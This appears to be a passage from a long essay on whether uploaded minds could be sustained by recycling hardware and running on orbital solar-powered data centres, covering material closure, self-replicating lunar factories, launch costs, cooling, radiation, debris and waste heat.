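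The Basel Action Network, which campaigns against the trade in toxic waste, estimates that 395 to 617 million tonnes of AI-related electronics could become scrap by 2050, as Heffernan (2026) reports in *Potential increase of AI-driven e-scrap higher than previously estimated*. The estimate covers servers, racks and power supplies as well as chips.

But many of these losses have little to do with physics. People leave old phones in drawers, and mining new metal is often cheaper than collecting old metal. A data centre operator knows where every server is, so a society of machines could probably collect nearly all of its scrap.

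Getting the rarer elements out of a chip is harder. Recyclers often shred circuit boards and melt them in a copper smelter. Gold, silver and palladium dissolve in the molten copper, and refiners can separate them later. Tantalum and the rare earths combine with oxygen and end up spread thinly through the slag. A different process could recover them, but it might lose the gold, and each extra process needs its own equipment and chemicals.

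Some of the quantities are also extremely small. A layer of hafnium oxide two nanometres thick covering a large AI chip would weigh about 16 micrograms, so it would take over 60,000 chips to collect a gram. But a kilogram would be enough for 60 million chips, ignoring factory waste, so a modest stockpile could last a very long time without any recycling.

Recycling works much better for products designed around one material. Lead car batteries are mostly lead, and rich countries recycle nearly all of them. Batteries as a whole do worse. UNITAR (2026) counted 15.6 million tonnes of spent batteries in 2024, 43% of which had no record of proper treatment. Engineers who expected to recycle the same computers forever would presumably use fewer elements and make the parts easy to separate.

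### Georgescu-Roegen's fourth law

The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen thought complete recycling was impossible in principle, and proposed a fourth law of thermodynamics to explain why. *The Material Entropy and the Fourth Law of Thermodynamics* lists several versions of it. The law concerns closed systems, which exchange energy with their surroundings but not matter. According to the law, matter in a closed system keeps degrading from an available form to an unavailable one that nobody can recycle, so the system can't do work at a constant rate forever. For example, the metal that rubs off coins and the rubber that rubs off tyres become unavailable because they spread too thinly to collect.

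The Earth is nearly a closed system. If the fourth law were true, uploaded minds on Earth would eventually run out of usable material however much sunlight they had. Georgescu-Roegen accepted a similar conclusion about people, writing in 1976 that even a shrinking economy couldn't last forever in a finite environment unless it was shrinking towards nothing.

Standard thermodynamics has no such law, though. The second law allows a recycling plant to reduce the entropy of its scrap, as long as the entropy of its surroundings rises by at least as much. The Earth can shed the extra entropy by radiating heat into space. The minimum energy for separation is also finite at any concentration above zero. By the formula, a kilogram of copper spread evenly through the whole planet would take only 2.3 megajoules to recover, about the energy in a 100-gram chocolate bar. Engineering limits, rather than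 a law of nature, would keep any machine from coming anywhere near that figure.

Ayres (1999), in *The second law, the fourth law, recycling and limits to growth*, concludes that the second law of thermodynamics doesn't forbid total recycling, and that nature provides counterexamples to the claim. But a stable system needs an outside source of useful energy, such as the Sun, and a large stockpile of inactive material.

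The stockpile is necessary because recyclers can't recover lost material instantly. Suppose a mind's 100 tonnes of hardware lose 200 kilograms a year to a waste heap, and machines can recover a thousandth of the heap each year. The heap grows until it contains 200 tonnes, when the machines recover 200 kilograms a year, as much as the hardware loses. The mind then needs no more fresh material, even though no single rebuild recycles everything. In total it needs 300 tonnes of material, three times as much as its hardware contains.

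Romeiro and Sá Earp (2012), in *The Entropy Law and the impossibility of perpetual economic growth*, make a weaker claim than Georgescu-Roegen's. They argue that every round of production and recycling must leave some waste in the environment, because otherwise production would be a perpetual motion machine. That waste uses up the limited capacity of ecosystems, so the material scale of the economy can't keep growing. The comparison with perpetual motion is unconvincing when the Sun supplies the energy. The argument about ecosystems is better, although servers need clean air and water less than people do. That argument also rules out only endless growth, which a constant population of uploaded minds could do without.

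Supporters of the fourth law could add that recovery machines wear out as well. Grinding a tonne of rock wears away roughly half a kilogram of steel from the mill. Extracting a tonne of copper from ordinary rock requires grinding 20,000 tonnes, which would wear away ten tonnes of steel. If steel were as rare as copper, recovery would fail. But the same rock contains about 1,000 tonnes of iron, enough to replace the lost steel many times over. As with energy return on investment, material recovery can sustain itself only if it yields more than it wears away.

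### One energy limit instead of many material limits

At present, an economy can run short of phosphorus, copper or fish separately. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, the ecologist Pueyo (2018) argues that superintelligent machines with extremely advanced technology could turn all these limits into a single limit on energy. The machines could use energy to recover dispersed minerals and to make good substitutes for scarce biological products.

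Pueyo notes that computers rely on increasingly scarce elements, which take an enormous amount of energy to recover once they have dispersed. This could limit how many intelligent machines there are. It could also keep people in work, because human bodies consist of common elements that nature already recycles, while machines might be too expensive to use for every job. The machines could still improve even if their numbers were limited. Pueyo compares them with ecosystems, where total growth often levels off while species that process more information replace simpler ones.

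Ordinary rock sets a rough upper limit on the energy needed to obtain copper, since no one would use more energy to recover it from waste than to extract it from rock. Suppose the 100-tonne mind loses a tonne of material every five years and replaces it all with copper from ordinary rock. Grinding the rock takes 1,000 gigajoules, less than a thousandth of the energy the mind uses in that time. Even if the chemistry took ten times as much energy as the grinding, the total would be under 1%. Rarer elements take far more energy per kilogram, but a computer needs much less of them. This supports Pueyo's idea of a single energy limit, and suggests that replacing materials would add fairly little to the energy use of a mind that already ran on megawatts. If a mind with the same 100 tonnes of hardware ran on 20 watts, replacing materials would take far more energy than running the mind.

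All this assumes that the machines have the equipment to do the work.

### Making every part

Material closure is the share of an industrial system's parts and materials that it can make without outside supply. Freitas and Zachary (1981) explain that full closure requires a system to make every kind of part it contains, in sufficient numbers and fast enough.

The length of the parts list is easy to underestimate. A factory that makes bearings needs a grinding machine, which contains a motor, which needs wire, and so on. If each part adds an average of *m* new parts, the full list is 1/(1 − *m*) times as long as the original, which is twice as long at *m* = 0.5 and ten times as long at *m* = 0.9. If *m* is 1 or more, the list never ends and the system can't achieve closure.

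The list must be finite, because the world economy already makes all its own machines. But Freitas and Zachary say nobody knows how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be. That minimum size is also missing from the argument that an energy descent would end uploaded life. A low minimum would help uploaded minds survive an industrial decline and make it easier for them to set up on their own.

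Chips are the hardest parts for machines to make for themselves. Making them requires very pure materials, specialist suppliers, and manufacturing machines that themselves contain chips. One of ASML's lithography machines weighs well over 100 tonnes. But finished chips weigh very little, so designers of space factories usually plan to import them, and call such imports "vitamin parts".

Closure measured by weight can therefore be misleading. A factory with 96% closure may be able to make its own frames, pipes and solar panels but none of its computers. Turyshev similarly notes that extra structural metal in a space settlement can't replace a missing sensor or catalyst. Uploaded minds that had outlived the rest of industry couldn't order the last 4% from elsewhere, as a lunar base can from Earth.

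### NASA's self-replicating lunar factory

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (eds. Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA study, examined whether a factory on the Moon could build a copy of itself. The factory would start as a 100-tonne "seed" landed on the surface. Robots would melt lunar soil into a basalt floor, dig up more soil around the edge and carry it to a chemical plant. Other machines would turn the purified elements into parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. The seed would produce its own weight in new equipment every year.

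To estimate closure, Freitas and Zachary compared the elements a factory needs with the elements in lunar soil. They defined an extraction ratio, the weight of soil a factory must process to get one unit of product. For a single element it is

*O*/(*E* × *I*)

where *O* is the element's share of the product, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the fraction the plant manages to extract. The scarcest element relative to need sets the ratio for the whole factory.

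A factory that used all 84 elements in American industry would have to process nearly 3,000 tonnes of soil per tonne of product to reach full closure. A factory using another list of 28 elements would need about 1,600 tonnes, and the lunar factory, which used only 18, would need 45. All three could exceed 90% closure with 2 to 14 tonnes. Freitas and Zachary concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90% to 95% and import the rest. Earlier designs for space factories that didn't copy themselves included planned imports of 4% to 10%.

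By this measure, a machine's own scrap is an almost perfect ore. It contains the right elements in the right proportions, so *O* and *I* are equal and the ratio is 1/*E*. If 93% of each element were recovered, as Freitas and Zachary assumed, 1.08 tonnes of scrap would yield a tonne of new equipment. That is a strong argument for recycling, though a recycler would still need another source of material to replace what it lost.

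An appendix to the NASA report, *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, estimates that a plant using 84 elements might take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself, because it would need so much soil to get the rare ones. Simpler designs that extracted only about half a dozen elements would reach 60% to 90% closure. A factory using 18 elements would process 4,000 tonnes of soil a year, containing 4 kilograms of boron, which would be enough for at least a tonne of chips.

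Hydrogen was the critical element. The soil would yield only 200 kilograms of it a year, and the factory would need all of that for its water, ammonia and acids, with an allowance of 5% for losses. A serious leak could therefore stop a 100-tonne factory that had plenty of iron and silicon. (Scientists have since found ice at the Moon's poles, which would ease the shortage.)

The appendix gives good reasons to think the elements are available, but it doesn't show that the factory could make every part. Showing that would have required an inventory of every component, which the NASA team left to later research.

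### Later designs

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, propose landing about 8 tonnes of machines that can't copy themselves, rather than a complete factory. These would build a cruder set from poor lunar alloys, 2.5 times as heavy for the same work, and each later generation would build a better one. People on Earth would supply the knowledge and control the robots at first. Metzger and colleagues compare this with starting from the machines of the 1700s and working forward to the present.

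In one model of a lunar industry, Earth sends between 12 and 41 tonnes in all, depending on how fast the industry builds. The industry's third generation makes 90% of its own electronics, the fourth 95%, the fifth 99% and the sixth 100%. Computer chips are among the last parts it starts making. If it could never make them, its imports from Earth would grow exponentially as it did, and within a few decades even tiny chips would be too expensive to launch.

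The percentages are targets that Metzger and colleagues put into the model. The result depends on their expectation that, after a couple more decades of progress, robots will build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people do on Earth. Metzger and colleagues do accept chips with fewer, larger transistors than the best on Earth, which would be easier to make.

Older kinds of chip would suit a lunar excavator, but they would be a serious problem for an uploaded mind. If the energy efficiency of chips improves by 40% a year, chips 20 years behind use over 800 times as much energy for the same work. Uploaded minds could therefore make closure easier by using simpler chips, but they would have to use more electricity or think more slowly.

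Other designers also leave out electronics or define closure more narrowly. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) describes a spacecraft that would copy most of itself but carry some components from Earth, since machines that print electronics, optics and solar panels are large and complex. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) aims for "full closure", but this means only that building the station's framework needs no more supplies after the seed arrives. Many of the seed's tools are too sophisticated for its robots to make.

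Ellery's *Are self replicating machines feasible* (2016) sets a stricter standard, requiring a factory to make all its own parts and all the tools for making them. Ellery calls near-total closure the most critical issue for self-replication. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) recommends building such machines mostly from common rock-forming minerals and says that adding asteroid material would allow full physical closure on the Moon.

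Turyshev's estimates for a space settlement are more cautious. A pilot plant that made 100 tonnes of equipment a year would cut deliveries from Earth over ten years from 1,000 tonnes to 419, but would still need imported inputs. Equipment must also arrive fast enough to make up for wear. In one case, with 3,000 tonnes arriving each year, wear would lengthen the time needed to complete the settlement from 9 years to about 13. With 1,000 tonnes a year, the settlement would never be complete. Turyshev expects resource pilots within 10 to 20 years, but thinks broad industrial renewal will take decades longer.

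### What robots can build now

Robots have long helped make robots. Freitas and Zachary describe a factory that the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc planned to open in November 1980, where about 100 people would supervise robots building other robots. The factory still needed metal and chips from elsewhere.

As of late 2026, chip plants are highly automated. Carriers on overhead rails move wafers between machines, and many of the workers maintain and repair the equipment. Humanoid robots have begun to do simple jobs in car factories, such as moving parts. AI now does much of the programming and some of the design work that once needed engineers, so it has probably advanced more than anything else on the NASA team's list. But no factory makes all the parts of its own machines.

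The mathematician John von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a sea of spare parts, which it picked out and joined into a copy of itself. *Robotic Budding* (2026), from a laboratory at Columbia University, describes a real robot that does something similar. Built from identical modules, it attaches spare modules to itself one by one, then releases them as a new robot of the same size and shape. People still have to make these complicated modules, so the robot does only a small part of what a machine society would have to do.

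### Recycling at home or mining in space

In *Writing about Singularity*, a discussion on LessWrong, a would-be novelist describes a future society that stays on Earth and recycles almost everything. Its immortal members take turns in stasis so that the planet has enough energy and materials for everyone. Another user asks why they would restrict themselves. People currently use the tiny part of the Sun's output that reaches Earth and the minerals within a few kilometres of its surface. Solar panels in space and mines on asteroids could multiply both.

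The novelist replies that huge solar collectors would take more material than the Solar System contains, and asks for numbers. The other user answers that a shell of very light collectors around the Sun, at the Earth's distance, would weigh about as much as one large asteroid. That is roughly right, but the collectors would have to weigh less than a gram per square metre, about a hundredth as much as office paper. If they were 100 times heavier, the same asteroid would still provide an area much larger than the Earth. The user suggests that robots could mine the Moon and launch the ore to factories in space, and notes that the asteroid belt is already a swarm of about a million objects. The novelist concedes the point about what is possible, but still wants the society to use its resources at a rate it could sustain for billions of years.

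Nobody has mined an asteroid yet. Spacecraft have brought back less than 130 grams of asteroid material in total, so asteroid mining is a long way from supplying a chip plant. The asteroid belt does hold plenty of material, about 2.4 billion billion tonnes. Eight billion uploaded minds with 100 tonnes of hardware each would need 800 billion tonnes to start with. If they rebuilt their hardware every five years and recovered 99% of the material, they would lose 1.6 billion tonnes a year, somewhat less than the world's current annual steel production. The belt could replace those losses for about 1.5 billion years.

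That figure assumes the belt contains the right elements in the right proportions. It doesn't, so particular elements would run out much sooner. The novelist's interest in recycling makes sense even with asteroids to mine, because at 90% recovery the belt would last only 150 million years.

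## Solar power and computing in orbit

Recycling could eliminate most of uploaded minds' need for new materials, but they would still need power. Defenders of uploading often propose getting it from space, where sunlight is stronger and almost constant. An orbital data centre is a satellite or group of satellites that runs computers on solar power. Several companies plan to build them for AI, and uploaded minds could presumably run on the same machines.

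### Sunlight without nights

Just outside the atmosphere, a panel that faces the Sun receives about 1,361 watts per square metre. On the ground it gets about 1,000 at best, and nothing at night. Most satellites in low orbit also lose sunlight about fifteen times a day, when they pass through the Earth's shadow. A dawn-dusk orbit avoids nearly all of this shadow by following the line between day and night and passing close to both poles. The Earth bulges slightly at the equator, and the pull of the bulge turns the orbit by about a degree a day, which keeps it lined up with the Sun all year.

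*Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), by the nonprofit research group Forethought, estimates that panels in such an orbit average 95% of their maximum output, compared with about 30% at a good site on Earth. Because sunlight is also stronger in orbit, a panel there produces roughly three to five times as much energy as the same panel on the ground.

### Sending down data instead of power

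An older idea is to beam the power to Earth. A satellite would turn its electricity into microwaves and aim them at a large antenna, which would turn them back into electricity. Philip Johnston, co-founder of Starcloud, says in Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings* that he and his partner looked at this first, but most of the energy gets lost on the way down. They also noticed that most new power projects on Earth were for data centres, so it made more sense to put the computers next to the panels and send down only the results.

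Data is much easier to send than power. A video call takes a few megabits per second, and a signal from low orbit reaches the ground in a few milliseconds. An uploaded mind in low orbit could talk to people on Earth without either side noticing a delay.

But beaming power to the ground lets the servers that run uploaded minds stay there, where technicians can repair them. The same power could also run a steelworks or a chip plant, unlike power that a satellite uses for computing.

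### A one-gigawatt station

Suppose a station needs one gigawatt and its panels turn 25% of sunlight into electricity. Each square metre then yields 340 watts, so the panels must cover about 3 square kilometres.

Practically all that electricity becomes heat, and in a vacuum the station can lose heat only by radiating it. A surface at a temperature of *T* kelvin radiates

*εσT*⁴

watts per square metre, where *σ* is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ and *ε* is the emissivity, which measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator. At 300 kelvin (27 °C) and an emissivity of 0.9, a flat panel that radiates from both sides gets rid of 827 watts per square metre. A gigawatt therefore takes about 1.2 square kilometres of radiator.

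This ignores the heat that the radiators absorb from the Sun and the Earth. Forethought estimates that a white-painted radiator at 20 °C emits 770 watts per square metre and absorbs 137. But it applies the paint's low absorption of sunlight to the Earth's infrared radiation too, and a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. The absorbed heat should be about 186 watts per square metre. For the one-gigawatt station, this raises the radiator area to about 1.6 square kilometres, or less if the radiators stay edge-on to the Sun. That is only about half the area of the solar panels.

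The station could run a million uploaded minds if each used one kilowatt. The lowest estimate of the computation a brain needs implies 625 watts per mind. If each mind used 625 kilowatts, the station could run 1,600. If each needed 3,500 GPUs at full load, which draw 9 megawatts, it could run only 111. Eight billion one-kilowatt minds would need 8,000 such stations, with panels covering roughly the area of Sardinia.

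### How heavy the radiators would be

Cooling is a common objection to orbital data centres. The radiators' area is manageable, but their weight could be a problem. Radiators on the International Space Station shed only about 13 watts of heat per kilogram. At that rate, shedding a gigawatt would take 77,000 tonnes of radiators, about 180 times the mass of the station.

Forethought thinks engineers can do far better, since nobody has had much reason to make light radiators. Thin carbon-fibre panels would weigh less and could run warmer than the space station's radiators, whose ammonia coolant leaves at about −40 °C. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a panel at 80 °C sheds more than twice as much as one at 20 °C. The chips limit how warm the panels can run, because they slow down at about 85 °C and the coolant has to be cooler than they are. Forethought expects radiators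 to shed 175 to 360 watts per kilogram, so a gigawatt would require 2,800 to 5,700 tonnes of them. In *Musk's Space Data Centers Are a Bet That Moore's Law Stays Slow*, Varma estimates a similar 3,300 tonnes with radiators at 75 °C.

Nobody has flown radiators like these at anything near this scale. But Forethought estimates that they would make up only 2% to 5% of the total cost, less than data centres on Earth spend on cooling. Even without improvements on the 1990s radiators, the extra cost would be about $3.5 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $100 per kilogram. That is a tenth of the data centre's cost, so cooling doesn't look like the main obstacle.

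### What a launch would have to cost

The price of getting to orbit matters much more. Forethought estimates it at about $1,500 per kilogram, while the investment firm ARK Invest estimates about $1,000 for SpaceX, which carries most of the world's cargo to orbit. At $1,500, launching a solar array like those on SpaceX's communications satellites costs over twenty times as much as making it.

Forethought expects the price to fall if Starship, SpaceX's very large new rocket, becomes fully reusable:

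| Launch cost per kilogram | How Starship could reach it | What the price would mean |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | Fly each booster 10 times and discard the upper stage | Power in orbit costs the same as off-grid power on Earth |
| $100 | Fly both stages 10 times | A whole data centre costs about the same in orbit as on Earth |
| $50 | Fly both stages 25 times | Power in orbit is cheaper than any source on Earth |

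The $250 threshold makes orbit look more competitive than it is, because it compares the cost of installing a kilowatt of steady power in each place without accounting for how long the equipment lasts. Equipment in orbit lasts only about five years, while solar panels on Earth last about thirty. When Forethought prices whole data centres, it spreads the cost of equipment on the ground over 20 years. If it did the same here, launches would have to cost less than $20 per kilogram for orbit to match off-grid power (ignoring interest).

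But that off-grid power comes from solar panels backed up by a gas turbine, and the argument from energy descent assumes a world that runs short of gas. Forethought also prices a site with only solar panels and batteries, which costs nearly four times as much, mostly because it needs enough batteries for several days of bad weather. Orbit would match that site at a launch price of nearly $1,100 per kilogram, or about $220 if the builder spread the cost over 20 years. Orbital power therefore looks considerably better in a world without fossil fuels. However, pausing the minds during bad weather would reduce the number of batteries needed on the ground, making orbit less attractive again.

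Cheap power saves only a modest amount, because most of the money goes on chips. A gigawatt of computing hardware costs $25.6 billion wherever it is. Over five years, Forethought estimates a total of $37.6 billion for a data centre on an ordinary grid and $36.8 billion for the cheapest off-grid one. In orbit, the total would be $48.2 billion at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, $35 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. The two cheaper cases also assume lighter equipment. Even in the most optimistic case, moving to orbit saves less than a fifth. At $100 per kilogram, a one-kilowatt mind would cost about $7,000 a year to run in orbit, including $5,100 for chips.

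### How soon it could happen

By early 2026 Starship had flown 11 times. SpaceX had caught boosters and flown one again, but it had never reused an upper stage, which has to survive temperatures above 1,400 °C on its way back. Forethought thinks orbital data centres could compete on cost within three to five years if development stays on schedule, but probably won't hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030. During the 2030s they might make up much or even most of the new capacity. These dates assume AI doesn't transform the economy first.

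In Forethought's slow scenario, Starship becomes rapidly reusable in mid-2030, and about 1,100 launches during 2031 put 4 gigawatts into orbit. In its fast scenario, rapid reuse arrives by 2027, and up to 100 gigawatts are in orbit by the end of 2030. Both scenarios would also need US regulators to allow more launches. When Forethought wrote, site approvals capped Starship at 145 launches a year, enough for about half a gigawatt.

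Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in January 2026 that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. But Travis Beals, who leads Google's orbital project, doesn't expect computing in orbit to become cheaper than on Earth within five years.

### A hundred times the price

Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data centre energy, went much further, saying that data centres in space could cost up to 100 times as much as those on the ground, according to TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*, published in November 2026. "Let's explore all the terrestrial options before we go extraterrestrial," she said. The investor Jim Chanos took her estimate to mean $5 trillion per gigawatt.

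Launch costs alone can't explain a tenfold difference in cost between computing in orbit and on Earth. Forethought's slow scenario implies about 41,000 tonnes of satellites per gigawatt, which would cost roughly $60 billion to launch at $1,500 per kilogram. With the chips and everything else, the total would be about three times the cost on Earth. Traditional space-grade solar cells, at $50 to $100 per watt instead of less than a dollar, would add another $80 billion to $160 billion, but the total would still be well below ten times the cost on Earth.

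A factor of 100 is more believable for prototypes. By Forethought's figures, a kilowatt on the ground costs about $38,000 over five years, so a one-kilowatt satellite at 100 times that would cost $3.8 million, which seems plausible for a one-off machine. Whether the price then falls depends on mass production as well as Starship, and nobody yet mass-produces data centre satellites.

Corio also said that the United States has enough power and that the bottleneck is permits and grid connections. If so, companies are interested in orbit mostly as a way to avoid delays on the ground, and their interest is weak evidence that the Earth is running short of energy.

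### What is in orbit now

In 2025, Starcloud launched Starcloud-1, a 60-kilogram satellite carrying an NVIDIA H100, and was running AI models on the chip within weeks. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has also run a language model in orbit.

Google launched its first Project Suncatcher test satellite on October 1, 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Google is taking the data center race off-planet*, describes it as about the size of a refrigerator, with four Google AI chips. The tests should last about a year, and an AI model on board has already written a haiku. But the satellite generates only about a kilowatt, so it can run just one chip at a time, and the chip has to pause after 15 or 20 minutes. If the satellite could sustain a kilowatt, that would be roughly enough to run one uploaded mind, on the lowest estimate.

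SpaceX's plan involves about a million times as many satellites. The company describes it as a first step towards harnessing "the Sun's full power", according to a public notice from the FCC (2026), the agency that licenses radio use in the United States. The FCC approved the plan, now called Starmind, on November 25, 2026. The satellites will be 70 to 75 metres long and orbit at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometres (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). Less than a week after the approval, NVIDIA announced a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform that it had redesigned for space with SpaceX (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). The platform, Kyber Galaxy, will go into the Starmind satellites and perhaps other companies' spacecraft (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*).

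The licence allows SpaceX to move slowly. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) gives the deadlines as one satellite by November 2033, 10% of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. SpaceX warned investors that its orbital data centres might never be commercially viable. Eight other companies have their own plans, including Blue Origin, which has applied to launch 51,600 satellites.

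If each Starmind satellite had only the 50-kilowatt array of SpaceX's latest communications satellites, the full million would produce 50 gigawatts, enough for 50 million one-kilowatt minds. But perhaps only half of the satellites would get near-constant sunlight. In the sample layout in SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), about 500,000 satellites orbit much nearer the equator, where they would spend up to a third of each orbit in the Earth's shadow. They would need batteries, or the minds running on them would have to pause for up to about half an hour, fifteen times a day.

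### Chips that nobody can replace

When a chip fails in orbit, no technician can swap it out in minutes as they could on Earth, so the share of the panels and radiators that served it goes to waste. Forethought assumes that 9% of the chips fail each year, so 62% (0.91⁵) still work after five years. To make up for the other 38%, it adds 38% to the cost of launch and all hardware except the chips.

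The 9% comes from failures that interrupted an AI training run on 16,384 of Meta's GPUs, but most of those GPUs probably needed only a restart. Delta replaced 0.82% of its H100s a year. At that rate, 96% would still work after five years, and the penalty would be very small. But vibration during launch and radiation afterwards could raise the rate, and nobody has run enough chips in orbit to know whether they do.

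A mind that needed many chips would also need fast links between them. At 50 kilowatts per satellite, a mind that drew 9 megawatts would need about 180 satellites. Present laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second, far less than the cables in a data centre. Forethought therefore expects orbital data centres to answer users' requests, which chips can handle separately, before they train large AI models. An emulation spread over many satellites is more like training, so it might have to run slowly or wait for a design like Starcloud's proposed station, in which 40-megawatt modules, each with enough power for four such minds, plug into a common frame.

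The links also determine how quickly a mind could leave a failing satellite. Sending a petabyte takes 22 hours at 100 gigabits per second and three months at 1 gigabit per second. Google hopes to fly satellites in tight clusters with links of up to 2 terabits per second, which would cut the transfer to a little over an hour.

### Radiation

High-energy particles slowly damage chips and sometimes flip bits in memory. At 550 kilometres, a chip behind a centimetre of aluminium would receive about 750 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) in five years. Google fired protons at one of its AI chips and saw the first irregularities in its memory at 2,000 rads, but no permanent failure even at 15,000.

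These results are reassuring for satellites at 550 kilometres, but SpaceX's sample layout puts about half its fleet between 946 and 1,002 kilometres and the rest around 700. At 800 kilometres the yearly radiation dose is 1,000 to 2,000 rads. Forethought expects chips at 800 to 1,000 kilometres to start degrading within a year or two even with shielding. Thicker shielding would help and would cost little compared with the chips it protects.

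Error-correcting codes fix nearly all flipped bits, but Forethought estimates that 0.01 to 0.1 errors per GPU per year would go uncorrected. An AI model that only answers questions can recover easily, since its weights don't change and the operator can reload them from a clean copy. An uploaded mind would lose some memories if it were reloaded from an old copy. Across 3,500 GPUs there would be 35 to 350 such errors a year, and repairing each one would require an up-to-date duplicate of the mind.

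A severe solar storm could overwhelm the error correction on many satellites at once. It would also heat the upper atmosphere, which would increase drag. Forethought says storms of that severity come every 150 to 500 years. That may be an acceptable risk for a satellite that lasts five years, but a mind that hoped to live for a thousand years would probably go through several such storms, so it would be wise to keep a copy on the ground.

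### Collisions and disposal

SpaceX's communications satellites have had no confirmed failures from debris in about 27,000 satellite-years, but this doesn't rule out a small risk. If the true rate were one failure per 9,000 satellite-years, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no failures in that time. At that rate, a fleet of a million satellites would lose about 110 a year, and each collision could scatter fragments that hit others.

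SpaceX argues that there is plenty of room, because its satellites would occupy only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometres. How reliably the satellites steer matters more than how much space they occupy. In the sample layout, some rings contain over 11,000 satellites about 4 kilometres apart, each passing the same point half a second after the one in front. This spacing can work because they all move in the same direction, as long as they keep their places. A satellite that loses control is more dangerous, especially near 1,000 kilometres, where the air is so thin that it could stay up for centuries. SpaceX says it will test satellites at low altitude before raising them, and that it had only one dead satellite in orbit as of March 2026.

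Forethought expects each satellite to last about five years, as SpaceX's current ones do. The thrusters last about that long, cheap silicon solar cells lose around 8% of their output each year, and by then newer chips do much more work for the same power. Operators usually dispose of a satellite by steering it into the atmosphere, where it burns up. With a million satellites, one would come down every two or three minutes.

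Satellites that burn up on re-entry leave aluminium oxide in the upper atmosphere, which might damage the ozone layer. Forethought estimates that 100 gigawatts of orbital data centres would leave 30 to 70 times as much as the large constellations now planned. SpaceX says it will start with far fewer satellites than the maximum and measure the effects. The FCC ruled that environmental effects were outside its jurisdiction. If the damage proved serious, operators could move old satellites to a "graveyard" orbit instead of burning them up, though this would take more propellant.

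### The factories are still on Earth

Running an uploaded mind in orbit could solve the problem of electricity, but it makes the problem of hardware worse. At 41,000 tonnes per gigawatt, a one-kilowatt mind needs about 41 kilograms of satellite, all of which burns up every five years, with none of the material recovered.

A million such minds would need about 55 Starship launches a year for as long as they lived. Eight billion would need about 1,200 launches a day to carry 66 million tonnes of new satellites a year, slightly more than the weight of all the electronic waste the world produced in 2022.

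The satellites would generate more energy than it takes to launch them. A Starship launch uses about 4,500 tonnes of propellant, including roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane, which holds about 50 terajoules. The 150 tonnes of satellites it carried would generate that much in a little over five months and nearly 12 times as much in five years, though counting the energy needed to build them would lower this ratio.

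Uploaded minds in orbit would use their solar power there, so the mines, smelters, chip plants and launch sites on Earth would still need their own energy supply. If that supply declined, launches of new satellites could stop even while existing ones had all the sunlight they could use. Beaming power to Earth would avoid this if enough of it arrived, because the factories could run on it too.

If launches stopped, minds in orbit would probably have less time than minds on the ground. If its solar cells lost 8% of their output each year and 9% of its chips failed each year, a satellite would have 43% of its power and 39% of its chips after ten years. Most satellites would have run out of propellant before then, and the lower ones would already have fallen. A data centre on Earth with a good stock of spares might keep going for decades. The minds in orbit could transmit copies of themselves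 to the ground before their satellites failed, if there were still somewhere to store them.

### What would have to come from space

One way to reduce dependence on Earth would be to make satellites last longer by having robots refuel them and replace their chips. In the forum discussion *will we really put data centers in space*, a reader objects that this is possible in theory but would cost orders of magnitude more than maintaining a building on Earth. That may well be true while new satellites are cheap. But minds cut off from Earth would die without these repairs, so the cost would matter less than whether the robots could make them without spare parts from Earth.

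Operators could also move old satellites to a graveyard orbit instead of burning them up in the atmosphere. The dead satellites would be an excellent source of raw material already in space. A gigawatt station would add about 8,200 tonnes of scrap a year. Taking it apart would require a plant in space, and nobody has built one yet.

Solar panels and radiators make up more than half the weight of the satellites in Forethought's conservative case. Factories on the Moon might make the panels first, since lunar soil has plenty of silicon and aluminium. The soil has very little carbon, so radiators made there would probably have to be aluminium, and somewhat heavier than carbon ones. The satellites would also need propellant, wiring, and structural parts, most of which are simple compared with the payload.

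Processors and memory would be the last parts still shipped from Earth. If a one-kilowatt mind needed 2 kilograms of these parts every five years, making everything else in space would cut its cargo from Earth by 95%. A million minds would then need fewer than three Starship launches a year instead of 55. The minds would still die out if the chip plants on Earth closed, so they would have to make chips in space too to be independent of Earth.

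## Limits that recycling and orbital solar power do not remove

Suppose machines can rebuild all their hardware from scrap, and solar panels in space supply as much electricity as anyone wants. Uploaded minds would still give off heat, which could overheat the Earth if enough of them lived there. Their numbers also couldn't grow by a steady percentage for more than a few thousand years, because nobody can reach new stars faster than light. Even a population that never grew would probably run out of usable energy eventually, though that could take an extremely long time.

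### Which kinds of power heat the Earth

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Coal, oil, gas and uranium release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the ground, so they add to the heat the Earth gets from the Sun. Power beamed down from satellites adds heat too, because most of that sunlight would have missed the Earth. A solar panel on the ground adds much less, because most of the sunlight it turns into electricity for a data centre would have warmed the ground anyway.

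Solar panels on the ground slightly increase the heat Earth absorbs because they are dark. As Balbi and Lingam (2024) explain in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, a panel absorbs some light that bare ground would have reflected into space. If a panel reflects 10% of the light and turns 20% into electricity, it adds half a unit of heat for each unit of electricity on grassland that reflects 20%, and 1.25 units on desert sand that reflects 35%. Beamed power adds about as much heat as the desert panel, while a nuclear plant adds around three units because it turns only a third of its heat into electricity.

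### How much extra heat is too much

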